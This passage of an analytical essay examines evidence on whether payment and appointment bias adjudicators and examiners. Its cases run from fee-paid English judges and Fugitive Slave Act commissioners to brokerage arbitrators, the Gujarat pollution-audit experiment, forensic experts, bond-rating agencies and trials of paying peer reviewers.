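The model assumes that the courts did not cooperate. The three courts had only 12 judges, who dealt with each other often and could perhaps have agreed to share the work. Klerman's best evidence that they didn't comes from arbitration. The courts as a group would have gained by refusing to support it, but a single court could earn fees by enforcing agreements to arbitrate. In *Vynior's Case* of 1607, the King's Bench held that a party could dismiss the arbitrator but would lose his own bond. After Parliament weakened such bonds, the courts enforced many agreements by punishing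 breaches as contempt of court. Klerman relies here on work by Henry Horwitz and James Oldham, who found that the printed reports of some decisions thought hostile to arbitration were inaccurate. This undermines the old accusation, which Landes and Posner took seriously, that judges suppressed arbitration to protect their fees.

### What changed when the fees stopped

The 1799 statute took fees away from all the Exchequer judges and from the ordinary judges of the other two courts. It raised their salaries but deducted any fees they received. The 1825 statutes took fees away from the two remaining chief justices. Parliament made these changes as part of moving nearly all officials from fees to salaries, not because it was worried about how judges ruled. Klerman therefore treats the timing as unrelated to any change already under way in the law.

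His first test compares all the reported cases in the King's Bench and Common Pleas in 1798 with those in 1800. He also compares one term's cases in 1824 with one term's in 1826. Plaintiffs won these shares, with the number of cases in brackets:

| Court | 1798 | 1800 | 1824 | 1826 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's Bench | 56% (100) | 40% (76) | 43% (28) | 35% (37) |
| Common Pleas | 54% (69) | 60% (73) | 53% (19) | 67% (18) |

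The theory predicts that plaintiffs would do worse in both courts, but they did better in the Common Pleas each time. Only the fall in their success in the King's Bench after 1798 is statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a change that large 4% of the time, and at least one such result in four independent comparisons about 15% of the time.

This test is weak even with more cases, because the parties choose which disputes reach a judge. If judges begin to demand better proof, lawyers will advise clients with poor claims to settle or give up. The remaining claims will be stronger, so plaintiffs may win about as often as before even though the law has turned against them. George Priest and Benjamin Klein popularized this argument in 1984, and Klerman accepts that it limits what his first test can show.

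His second test uses leading cases, which decide new legal questions. Someone will eventually take such a question to judgment, however many other disputes settle out of court. He collected the tort and contract cases cited in two modern legal histories, by John Baker and David Ibbetson, and the older English cases in a torts textbook by Richard Epstein. Plaintiffs won 69% of the 302 cases from 1600 to 1798 and 57% of the 203 cases from 1800 to 1872, a statistically significant fall. The rate fell from 76% to 61% in Baker, from 64% to 60% in Ibbetson and from 58% to 39% in Epstein, but only the fall in Baker is statistically significant on its own.

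The timing is a problem, however, because the plaintiffs' share of wins fell while the judges were still collecting fees. Plaintiffs won about 72% of the leading cases from 1600 to 1774, based on Klerman's combined figures for those periods, and 54% from 1775 to 1798. The share fell by 18 points before the statute and rose by three points after it.

Klerman attributes the low figure largely to nine wins for defendants in the King's Bench between 1790 and 1795, which only Ibbetson cites. Without them, the plaintiffs' share for 1775 to 1798 would be about 66%, within the range of earlier periods. But removing only defendants' wins is bound to raise the plaintiffs' share, and nothing suggests these nine rulings were less genuine than the others.

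The 1825 statutes had no visible effect. Plaintiffs won 56% of leading cases from 1800 to 1824 and 57% from 1826 to 1872. Klerman points out that four judges decided these cases together, so a change in one judge's pay may have made little difference. That is plausible, but the chief justices had the most fee income to lose. In 1797 the Chief Justice of the King's Bench received more than four times as much in fees as each of his colleagues.

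The third test looks at statutes that changed the law of contract and tort. If the courts leaned towards plaintiffs, Parliament should mostly have corrected them in favour of defendants, and the balance should have shifted once the fees stopped. Settlements cannot distort this test, because Parliament was responding to the rules and not to a sample of disputes. Baker, Ibbetson and another historian, A.W.B. Simpson, cite 28 such statutes from before 1799 and 10 from afterwards. Of the earlier statutes, 41% favoured plaintiffs, compared with 80% of the later ones.

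Many of the statutes that favoured plaintiffs concerned copyright. Parliament passed them after the House of Lords, as the final court of appeal, ruled in 1774 that copyright did not exist at common law. The Lords heard cases because the losing side appealed, so they had no reason to attract plaintiffs. Without the copyright statutes, the share favouring plaintiffs rises from 25% of 22 statutes to 50% of four. This is the predicted direction, but there are far too few statutes for the rise to be significant.

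Klerman also thinks it is hardly a coincidence that English judges developed their best-known rules against plaintiffs after 1799. An 1837 ruling helped stop workers from suing an employer over a fellow worker's carelessness, and an 1842 ruling stopped consumers from suing a manufacturer who had not sold to them directly. But both rulings came about four decades after the 1799 statute, which leaves time for many other causes. One rival explanation is that judges had begun to favour business, but Klerman rejects it because most of them came from the landed gentry and some of their decisions threatened a common form of company.

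The English records are consistent with a modest lean towards plaintiffs, but they do not support the idea that the courts were blatantly partisan. They also do not establish that fees caused the lean. A win rate of 72% is not enough by itself to show that judges were biased, since nobody knows how many of those plaintiffs deserved to win.

### Ten dollars for a return, five for a release

An English judge received the same fee whoever won. In 1850 the United States Congress created a fee that depended on the verdict.

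Judges in England and the colonies commonly took fees, but the practice was controversial by the time the American constitution was written. According to *Judicial Compensation and the Definition of Judicial Power in the Early Republic*, the framers apparently expected federal judges to live on salaries alone, and people understood that fee-paid judges had a financial interest in widening their jurisdiction. But the federal courts also used part-time commissioners, paid by the case, for minor tasks such as taking bail.

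The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 gave these commissioners power to decide whether a person claimed by a slaveholder had escaped from slavery. A commissioner earned $10 for ordering the person's return and $5 for ordering a release (Lee 2023, *Ten Dollar Judges*). A senator from New Hampshire called the commissioners "ten dollar judges". The wording reproduced in Mass Moments' *Southern Slave Holders Dictate to the North* tied the higher fee to delivery of a certificate of return, so Congress could present the difference as pay for extra paperwork. The claimant paid the fee, according to an anti-slavery tract available from Project Gutenberg. The fee was therefore both party-paid and outcome-contingent, the combination to which the agency-cost argument applies most strongly.

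Most hearings ended in a return. Stanley Campbell's 1968 count, the standard for decades, was 157 returns among 191 people (82%). Wingert (2023), in *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860*, searched digitised newspapers and court files and found that Campbell had counted some cases twice and included kidnappings that no federal officer had authorised. The corrected count is 107 returns among 135 people (79%). Dickinson College's *After 1850* warns that even the number of cases and their outcomes are surprisingly hard to establish.

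The rest of the Act would explain a high rate of rulings for claimants even without the fee. The accused could not testify or ask for a jury, and the commissioner's ruling was final. The claimant could prove ownership with a certificate from a court in his own state. Pursuing someone could also cost as much as the slaveholder thought that person was worth, so those who went ahead probably expected to win.

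The sums were small too. Four commissioners accounted for half of all the returns, about 13 each. At an extra $5 per return, they earned an average of roughly $67 each over the decade for deciding in the slaveholders' favour.

Many commissioners stood to lose much more than that by enforcing the Act, because they practised law or ran for office in towns where it was unpopular. Wingert describes a commissioner in Detroit who turned away a Tennessee slaveholder in 1850, admitting that issuing a warrant would lose him money and damage his reputation. One in Columbus, Ohio, locked his office and rode out of town when two claimants arrived. In Indianapolis, William Sullivan gave John Freeman's lawyers nine weeks to prepare, although the Act did not provide for a trial, and then released Freeman.

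Others resigned or refused to issue warrants, which left much of the work to those most willing to do it. About 40 commissioners handled cases during the decade, and some of the four most active might have ruled the same way for a flat fee. Salaried federal judges also occasionally heard claims under the Act. Comparing their rulings with the commissioners' in similar cases would test the fee's effect better than the overall share of people returned, though the comparison would still have to account for claimants choosing whom to approach.

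### A temptation is enough for the courts

Congress repealed the Act in 1864 but kept paying commissioners by fee. Nearly 2,000 of them were serving by 1878, and in 1896 Congress set them a uniform fee schedule. Congress created the office of today's salaried magistrate judges in 1968, and Lee traces it partly to the powers that commissioners gained in 1850.

Fee-paid judging lasted even longer in towns and counties, and defendants challenged it under the constitutional guarantee of due process. 600 Camp's *Misaligned Incentives* (2019), an article on a law blog, summarises three of the main decisions:

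- In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a mayor tried people accused of breaking the state's alcohol ban, without a jury. If he convicted them, he received costs on top of his salary, and if he acquitted them he received nothing extra. The Supreme Court held that this violated due process.
- In *Brown v. Vance* (1981), a federal appeals court struck down Mississippi's fees for justices of the peace, whose pay depended on how many cases came to them. The fee didn't depend on the verdict, but justices could attract more cases by ruling for plaintiffs and prosecutors.
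- In *Caliste v. Cantrell* (2019), the same appeals court ruled against a system in which a share of defendants' bail bonds went into a fund for judges' expenses. A magistrate who required more bonds had more money for the court.

*Brown v. Vance* is close to Klerman's theory, because whoever files the case brings the judge income. A judge may also have a conflict of interest without receiving any money personally. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the mayor of an Ohio village fined a driver $100 in a traffic court that supplied a large part of the village budget. The Supreme Court thought that his responsibility for the village's finances could make him want to keep the fines high.

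*Paid Per Ticket* (2013), a column in the Indiana state courts' magazine, *Indiana Court Times*, quotes the test from that case. A procedure is unlawful if it might tempt an ordinary person, sitting as judge, to convict without enough proof or to treat the two sides unequally. A defendant can therefore win without proving that money changed the verdict.

That is a sensible rule for a court, because a single trial almost never shows why a judge convicted. Klerman had about 500 leading cases from nearly three centuries and still could not settle the question. But these rulings are not evidence that fee-paid judges convicted more innocent people than salaried ones, which would require comparing their verdicts in similar cases.

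Indiana's main trial judges receive fixed salaries, but in 2013 local councils could still set the pay of some town and city judges, and some councils varied it each year with the number of cases filed. Indiana Court Times acknowledges that this simple form of performance pay appeals to councils because many businesses pay for output. But it warns that a judge paid this way may favour the police or others who bring cases, and that the public will suspect even an honest judge of doing so. State court administrators have recommended sending fines and fees to the government account that funds the courts, and never earmarking them for the benefit of a judge or court official.

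### Salaried judges who still want cases

Salaried judges can still have reasons to attract plaintiffs. Some enjoy the power and prestige of deciding important disputes, and those who trust their own judgement may want to decide more cases. Daniel Klerman and Greg Reilly argue in *Forum Selling* (2016) that judges tried to attract plaintiffs to the Eastern District of Texas, a federal court where judges have fixed salaries and life tenure.

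Before 2017, patent holders could choose almost any federal district in which to sue a company that sold its products nationally. According to Klerman and Reilly, judges in the Eastern District of Texas made their procedures attractive to patent holders, for example by making it harder for defendants to end a case before trial or move it to another district. The judges' possible motives included prestige and the business that lawsuits brought to local lawyers and hotels. By 2015 the district was receiving more than 40% of new American patent suits. The Supreme Court narrowed plaintiffs' choice of court in 2017, and many of the suits moved elsewhere.

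Only a few judges need to behave this way, because plaintiffs can all go to them. The episode suggests that even without fees, English judges would still have competed for cases as long as plaintiffs could choose the court. Assigning cases to courts by fixed rules addresses both the fee and prestige motives.

### Arbitrators whom one side knows better

Arbitrators are still paid fees rather than salaries. Those who hear foreign investors' claims against governments depend on investors to bring the cases. But governments also have influence, because each side normally appoints one of the three panel members, and governments can renegotiate or leave a treaty if they dislike the awards made under it, much as Parliament could overrule the common-law courts. Counting wins would not show which side has more influence over arbitrators, because investors choose which claims to bring and many cases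 settle.

The record is better for disputes between American customers and their stockbrokers. Almost all brokerage contracts require customers to use arbitration instead of the courts. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studied about 5,000 of these cases from 1998 to 2019. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokers' regulator, gives both sides the same randomly generated list of arbitrators. Each side can strike a limited number of names, and arbitrators are paid only if they are chosen.

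Suppose a list has nine arbitrators, ranked from 1 (friendliest to customers) to 9 (friendliest to firms), and each side may strike three. If both sides know the arbitrators, the firm strikes 1 to 3 and the customer strikes 7 to 9. The arbitrator then comes from 4 to 6, with an average position of 5. If the customer knows nothing about the arbitrators and strikes at random, the firm still strikes 1 to 3, and the average position of those left rises to 6.5.

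In the records, arbitrators friendly to the industry were 50% more likely to be chosen from the list than those friendly to customers. Where the whole list survives, Egan and colleagues compared arbitrators within the same dispute and found that firms were better than customers at removing the names they disliked. A firm's advantage grew with its experience of arbitration and shrank when the customer hired a lawyer who specialised in it. Brokers reportedly keep private rankings of arbitrators for this purpose.

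An arbitrator who is one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awards customers 14 percentage points less of the amount they claim. In the median case, where the customer asks for $240,000, that is $33,600 less.

Earlier studies of disputes between employers and unions found that arbitrators were largely interchangeable. Both sides in those disputes know the arbitrators well, as Landes and Posner's argument for mutual consent requires. In the brokerage cases, only one side knows enough about the arbitrators to use its veto.

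If only firms can tell which arbitrators are lenient, arbitrators also have a reason to change how they decide. Each avoids being struck from the list by becoming slightly friendlier to firms than the others on it. Since the others have the same incentive, arbitrators who cared only about money would all become as friendly to firms as possible, even if each began with a fair view of what customers deserved. In practice, most are presumably reluctant to make awards they think unfair, which limits how far they move in the firms' favor.

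Comparing arbitrators cannot reveal a shift towards firms that all of them make, so Egan and colleagues estimated it with a model fitted to the data. In the model, choosing arbitrators without any input from the parties would raise the average award by about $60,000, or 8% of the amount claimed. Firms' skill at striking names accounts for about 60% of that increase, and arbitrators' competition for work accounts for 40%. A well-informed customer can avoid the first loss but not the second, because every arbitrator left on the list has already shifted towards the firms.

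The selection from random lists is stronger evidence than the $60,000 figure, which depends on a model of what arbitrators would award if they did not need to be chosen. Neither shows what the right award is in a particular dispute, because a customer may ask for far too much and an arbitrator who grants little of it may be correct.

Some popular reforms could also hurt customers, according to the model. Egan and colleagues estimate that doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would try harder to please the side that can tell which of them favour it. The regulator had suggested that higher pay might help customers. Giving each side more strikes would help informed customers but hurt uninformed ones. Weaker financial incentives, possibly combined with a flat wage, could reduce the slant.

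## Experiments that changed who pays the examiner

Experiments can come close to showing how the same judge would have ruled if someone else had been paying, which court records cannot show. They do this by randomly choosing either the payer or the side examiners are told they are working for. Duflo and colleagues randomized the payer in Gujarat in 2009 and 2010, when they and the state's pollution regulator changed the audit system for about half of a group of 473 plants.

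### Two audit systems side by side

Most of the plants were textile factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. Under the old system, a plant hired its own auditor and paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. The rules already barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

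The old system continued at 240 plants. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to back-check a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy, as measured by these back-checks.

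The accuracy scheme paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half of the auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter, which kept the average at 45,000. Auditors therefore competed with each other for the higher rates. The accuracy formula averaged each auditor's errors across pollutants, so a reading that was too high for one pollutant could cancel out a reading that was too low for another.

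Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. They did not warn the auditors or use these results to set anyone's pay.

### What the auditors reported

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns particulates, the fine dust from boiler chimneys. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range.

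The back-checks did not show the same bunching, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass. There were also more very clean plants in the back-checks than in the auditors' reports. An auditor who wanted only to flatter clients would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for auditors to write down a narrow pass by default than to measure and document a very low reading.

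The table shows the results for both systems near the end of the second year. The figures for all pollutants are calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: back-checks | New system: auditors | New system: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, all pollutants | 84.5% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Just below the limit, all pollutants | 36.7% | 9.7% | 17.9% | 9.4% |
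| Just below the limit, particulates | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system falsely passed about 29% of readings, judging by the difference between their pass rate and the back-checks' pass rate. Under the new system the difference was about 5%, a fall of roughly 80%. Auditors still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the back-checks did, so some false reporting remained.

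Under both systems, about 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of plant that tended not to file, their estimate of the reduction in false passes fell from 23 percentage points to 19.

### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, Duflo and colleagues' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

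The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, and that rise could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, which fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to lose from a truthful report.

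The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the effect, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were genuine, because these plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

Inspecting plants more often had less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to one of their funders, describes a second experiment in which recently retired officials raised the number of government inspections from roughly two a year to four. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but in the preliminary results their pollution did not fall significantly.

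### Taking the package apart

The researchers applied the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately and because they expected some to fail alone. For example, a plant that still chose its auditor could shop for a lenient one even if a central pool paid the fee.

Firms that worked under both systems passed fewer readings at the plants to which the researchers had assigned them than at the plants that had hired them. The new system therefore did more than attract better auditors. Extra income cannot explain the difference either, because a firm could have spent it on better work at all its plants.

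Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who switched to taking real measurements spent an extra 26,000 rupees per plant, but the new system paid 21,000 more than the old one. The average auditor could have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent the readings. Auditors probably did the work because they expected that back-checks would expose them and that they would lose future assignments or even their licence.

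Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus, one part of the package, improved reporting. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system, after falling throughout the first year. Auditors had been underreporting pollution, so the higher readings were probably more accurate.

But all the auditors in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so they can't be compared with similar auditors who weren't eligible. The researchers also reassigned auditors that year and showed them how the formula would have scored their first-year readings. An auditor who had just seen a poor score might have become more careful even without a bonus. The difference between the top and bottom rates was 17,500 rupees, less than the 26,000 that real measurements cost, so the bonus alone would not have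 persuaded an auditor who cared only about immediate profit to take them.

Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also improved reporting on their own. Near the end of the trial, the researchers back-checked plants under the old system for the first time. Audit firms with a recently checked client then began to report more accurately at other plants under that system, apparently because they realised that those might be checked too.

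### Whether the reform lasted

Gujarat adopted much of the package statewide in January 2015. According to 3ie, which helped to fund the trial, the new rules provided for random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic experts. 3ie does not list the accuracy bonus among the changes. J-PAL says that software has assigned the auditors since March 2015, so neither the regulator's staff nor the auditors can influence the choice.

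The researchers raised the money for the trial's central pool, so plants under the new system paid nothing for their audits. Under the state's rules, plants pay a fixed amount. This is consistent with the agency-cost argument as long as the plant controls neither the choice of auditor nor the fee, but the trial did not test an arrangement in which plants pay.

Random assignment was still in use five years later. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reproduces a notice that the regulator would allot auditors "through randomization" for 2020–21, after a pandemic delay.

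It is less clear whether the audits stayed accurate. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor, reviewed the environmental audits of 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. It found mismatches between the auditors' air samples and data from the regulator's own inspections and continuous monitors. It does not state whether the auditors' figures were too low, and honest readings taken on different days would also differ. The auditors calculated a unit's total air pollution emissions in only six of the 26 audits, and five of those calculations were wrong. The regulator did not raise the missing figures with the auditors. The public could not see the audit reports.

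India introduced national rules for environmental auditors in 2025. LiveLaw's *Green Audits* says that the rules provide for random assignment of auditors and bar them from auditing companies in which they have a financial stake. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not mention the conflict of interest that payment can create.

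### Experts who believed that one side had hired them

A Gujarat auditor could keep a client by inventing a reading. Expert witnesses usually have a subtler task, such as judging how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Lawyers tend to get helpful opinions from the experts they hire, but they may have chosen experts who already held those opinions.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, removed the lawyers' choice of expert. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to Big Think, there were four files, all from real past cases. The experts scored each offender on two widely used scales for risk of reoffending.

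Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a difference of that size means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Other differences were smaller, so 0.85 overstates the typical effect.

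The experiment compares the two sides only with each other, so it does not show whether prosecution experts scored too high, defence experts scored too low, or both.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on a law blog, distinguishes three kinds of biased expert: "hired guns" who knowingly say what the client wants, experts who unconsciously try to be good members of the team, and experts whose unusual views happen to suit the client. The study it discusses deceived experts at random about who employed them, which rules out the third explanation. The post suggests that the bias in the study was mainly unconscious, though some of the experts may have been acting as hired guns.

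The experts' reactions are weak evidence for the unconscious explanation. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent them the scores so that they could compare themselves with the others. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts still did not see themselves as biased, but people who knowingly shaded their scores would probably deny it too. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises research suggesting that poor evidence makes experts more likely to side with their client, perhaps because they have more doubts to settle in the client's favour.

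### Arbitrators told who had appointed them

When each side appoints one member of an arbitration panel, past awards cannot show whether being appointed by one side biases an arbitrator, because parties look for arbitrators who are already likely to agree with them.

Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, gave arbitration experts around the world hypothetical cases to decide. They told some that one of the parties had appointed them, and told others that the appointment was "blind", meaning they would not know who had chosen them (Puig, *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, Wolters Kluwer). The arbitrators tended to favour a party they believed had appointed them. The study used more than 250 responses (Simson, 2016, *Party-Appointed Arbitrators Favor Their Appointers*).

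The cases were hypothetical, so an arbitrator's answer could not lead to another appointment. This makes a purely financial explanation less likely, though arbitrators may have answered from habits formed in paid work. Without real stakes, it is also hard to know how large the bias would be in practice. A real arbitrator has to defend an opinion to two colleagues, one of whom the other side appointed.

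*Reconceptualizing the party-appointed arbitrator and the meaning of impartiality* (2023) argues that most empirical claims about the bias of these arbitrators are deeply flawed in both substance and method. That objection is strongest against studies that count how arbitrators voted in real cases, because a vote for the appointing party could reflect either the party's choice of a sympathetic arbitrator or the arbitrator's loyalty to the party. Experiments can separate the two by randomly assigning arbitrators to parties, but answers to a survey are still not equivalent to decisions in a real case.

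Blind appointment would remove only part of the problem. An arbitrator who does not know which side appointed them cannot favour that side in return, but a party can still appoint someone whose published views support its case.

### A rating agency that changed its customers

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for these ratings. In 1970 Moody's, one of the two big American agencies, began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and the other, Standard & Poor's (S&P), did the same in 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

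*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. This comparison accounts for changes in the economy, which would have affected both agencies.

S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that promised it higher fees and for bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers needed more help. If S&P had become more optimistic in general, its ratings should have risen for other bonds as well.

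The change was not randomly assigned, and S&P may have changed its methods around the same time. Moody's is also a weak benchmark because issuers were already paying it. When S&P's ratings caught up with Moody's, they could have become equally inflated, or they could have been too harsh before and become more accurate.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports the second reading. It finds that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies that investors paid. It therefore interprets the higher ratings in Jiang and colleagues' study as better informed. Both findings can be true, because an agency that works with an issuer may learn more about the company and still rate it leniently when a large fee is at stake.

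Later evidence suggests bias. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by both kinds of agency. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, a type of complex security. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

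### How far reputation helps

Rating agencies have long answered such criticism by arguing that their business depends so heavily on investors' trust that no single fee is worth risking it. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out this argument, then cites studies, including Jiang and colleagues', which found that ratings still depend on who pays.

Duflo and colleagues report some evidence from a companion study, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), that auditors in Gujarat known for accuracy could charge more, even though the plants chose and paid them. Some plants may have wanted a report that the regulator would believe, or an honest account of their own equipment. The chance to charge more gave auditors a reason to be accurate that partly offset the reward for leniency.

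Reputation was plainly not enough to stop false reporting in that market. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it should work better where a few large firms dominate, because each has more to lose. But they add that, judging by recent American history, even very concentrated markets may need a regulator to keep reports reliable.

### Money, selection or loyalty

The effects in these studies are hard to rank by size because their standard deviations measure different things. The auditors' average reading in Gujarat was 0.30 standard deviations too low, and the largest gap between the forensic experts was 0.85, but this doesn't show that the experts were more biased. In Gujarat, the standard deviation reflects how much pollution varies between plants. For one measure of organic waste in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre and the legal limit was 30, so a shift of only 0.13 standard deviations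 was almost as large as the limit. The forensic experts all scored the same offenders, so their standard deviation reflects only how much they disagreed with each other.

The rating study uses another measure, the gap between S&P and Moody's, which S&P's move closed entirely. The arbitrators judged invented cases, so their answers cannot be converted into a share of real awards. All four studies found that examiners tended to favour the side that paid or appointed them, but only the Gujarat trial compared their verdicts with independent measurements of the facts taken at the time.

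The experiments also suggest different causes. Selection, in which a party picks an examiner who already favours it, cannot explain the results for forensic experts or arbitrators, because the researchers decided at random what each person was told. It also cannot explain why the same Gujarat firms reported differently under the two systems. Selection probably adds to the bias in ordinary practice, where parties choose their examiners, but a trial that assigns the side at random does not measure this extra bias.

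Money is the most convincing explanation for the auditors' behavior in Gujarat. An auditor who never took a reading had no ambiguous evidence to interpret in the client's favor, but saved the cost of testing and protected future fees. Money also fits the rating study well. S&P's ratings rose where expected fees were higher, though analysts may also feel more loyal to large clients.

Loyalty is the best explanation for the arbitrators, who had no money at stake in their answers. It is also plausible for the forensic experts, but they believed they had a real client and may have hoped for more work.

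A fixed fee and random assignment remove the financial reward for leniency, but they do not stop experts from feeling loyal to the side they are assigned to. A court could avoid that loyalty by appointing the expert itself, or by having someone else pass on the files without saying who asked for the opinion.

Gujarat's auditors had to visit the plants, so they could not work blind. Paying them from a central pool could have shifted their loyalty to the regulator and led them to exaggerate pollution, but the back-checks show no sign that this happened on average. The new system removed about 70% of the underreporting, and the auditors' readings were still slightly too low.

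## Trials of paying reviewers for their work

Unlike a Gujarat plant hiring its auditor, a scientific journal has little stake in whether a referee recommends publication. Journals that pay referees at all usually pay the same fee for either recommendation. Journals that charge authors for each published paper do gain from accepting more of them, but the referee gets no share of that gain. Trials at journals therefore mainly test whether payment makes referees work faster or more carefully.

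### Two hundred and fifty dollars a review

*Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, reports a trial of paying reviewers at *Critical Care Medicine*, a specialist medical journal. From September 2023 to March 2024, the journal alternated every two weeks between offering reviewers $250 for a report and offering nothing. It sent 715 invitations, 414 of them with the offer. The table shows the results, including figures for prompt reviews from *A test of pay for peer review* (2025), a blog post about the trial.

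| | No offer | $250 offer |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 47.8% | 52.7% |
| Invitations that led to a completed review | 42.2% | 49.8% |
| Invitations that led to a review within two weeks | about 32% | about 42% |
| Median time to complete a review | 12 days | 11 days |
| Median quality score out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

Chance could easily explain the difference in acceptances. It is less likely to explain the difference in completed reviews, since a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Part of the gain in completed reviews came from a higher delivery rate, as 94% of reviewers who accepted with the offer delivered a report, compared with 88% of those who accepted without it.

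According to a supplement by Maslove and Cotton (2025), *Effect of incentives on peer review completion*, the trial was large enough to reliably detect a rise of about 9 to 11 percentage points, but the observed rise was 7.6. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 15 points.

The editors who handled the papers scored the reports. On Maslove and Cotton's scale, most decent reviews should score 71 to 80, which means their comments help the editor reach a decision. A score above 90 requires something exceptional, such as catching an important flaw that others missed. The scale measures how helpful and thorough a report looks to an editor, who may not know whether its criticisms are right.

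The editors scored only 205 of the 333 reports. Judging by the spread of the scores, a sample of that size had a good chance of revealing a difference of about six points, if editors scored similar shares of the paid and unpaid reports, but probably not a difference of two or three. The middle half of the scores ran from 66 to 90 with the offer of payment and from 70 to 85 without it. The wider spread could be chance, or the money could have attracted both better and worse reviews.

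Most of the money went to people who would have reviewed for nothing. For every 100 invitations with the offer, the journal paid about $12,450 for 50 reviews, only 7.6 more than it would have received without paying. Each extra review cost about $1,640. In *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, Cotton and colleagues estimate that paying for every review would cost this journal nearly $150,000 a year. Cotton told Chagas (2025), in *Peer review in the spotlight*, that the benefits are probably too small to justify the cost at most journals, though payment might be worthwhile in a pandemic.

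### What a deadline does without money

In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) separated the effect of cash from that of a deadline. In 2010 and 2011, they randomly assigned about 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. The editors chose referees without seeing which group they were in.

| Deadline | Extra incentive | Invitations accepted | Median review time |
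|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | None | 67.6% | 48 days |
| Four weeks | None | 64.1% | 36 days |
| Four weeks | $100 gift card for meeting the deadline | 72.0% | 28 days |
| Six weeks | Public list of referees' names and review times | 61.1% | about 45.5 days |

Shortening the deadline by two and a half weeks saved 12 days and cost the journal nothing, even though referees faced no penalty for missing it. Adding the gift card saved another eight days. The referees who accepted under the shorter deadline, with or without the gift card, had taken about as long over earlier reviews as the control group had, so the incentives seem to have made referees work faster rather than attracted faster referees. Tenured professors responded less than their junior colleagues to the deadline and the gift card, and more to the public list.

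Referees who could earn the gift card for speed wrote slightly shorter reports, but editors followed their recommendations as often as before. How often editors follow recommendations is a rough measure of whether paying for speed makes referees careless, because an editor can follow a careless recommendation without noticing.

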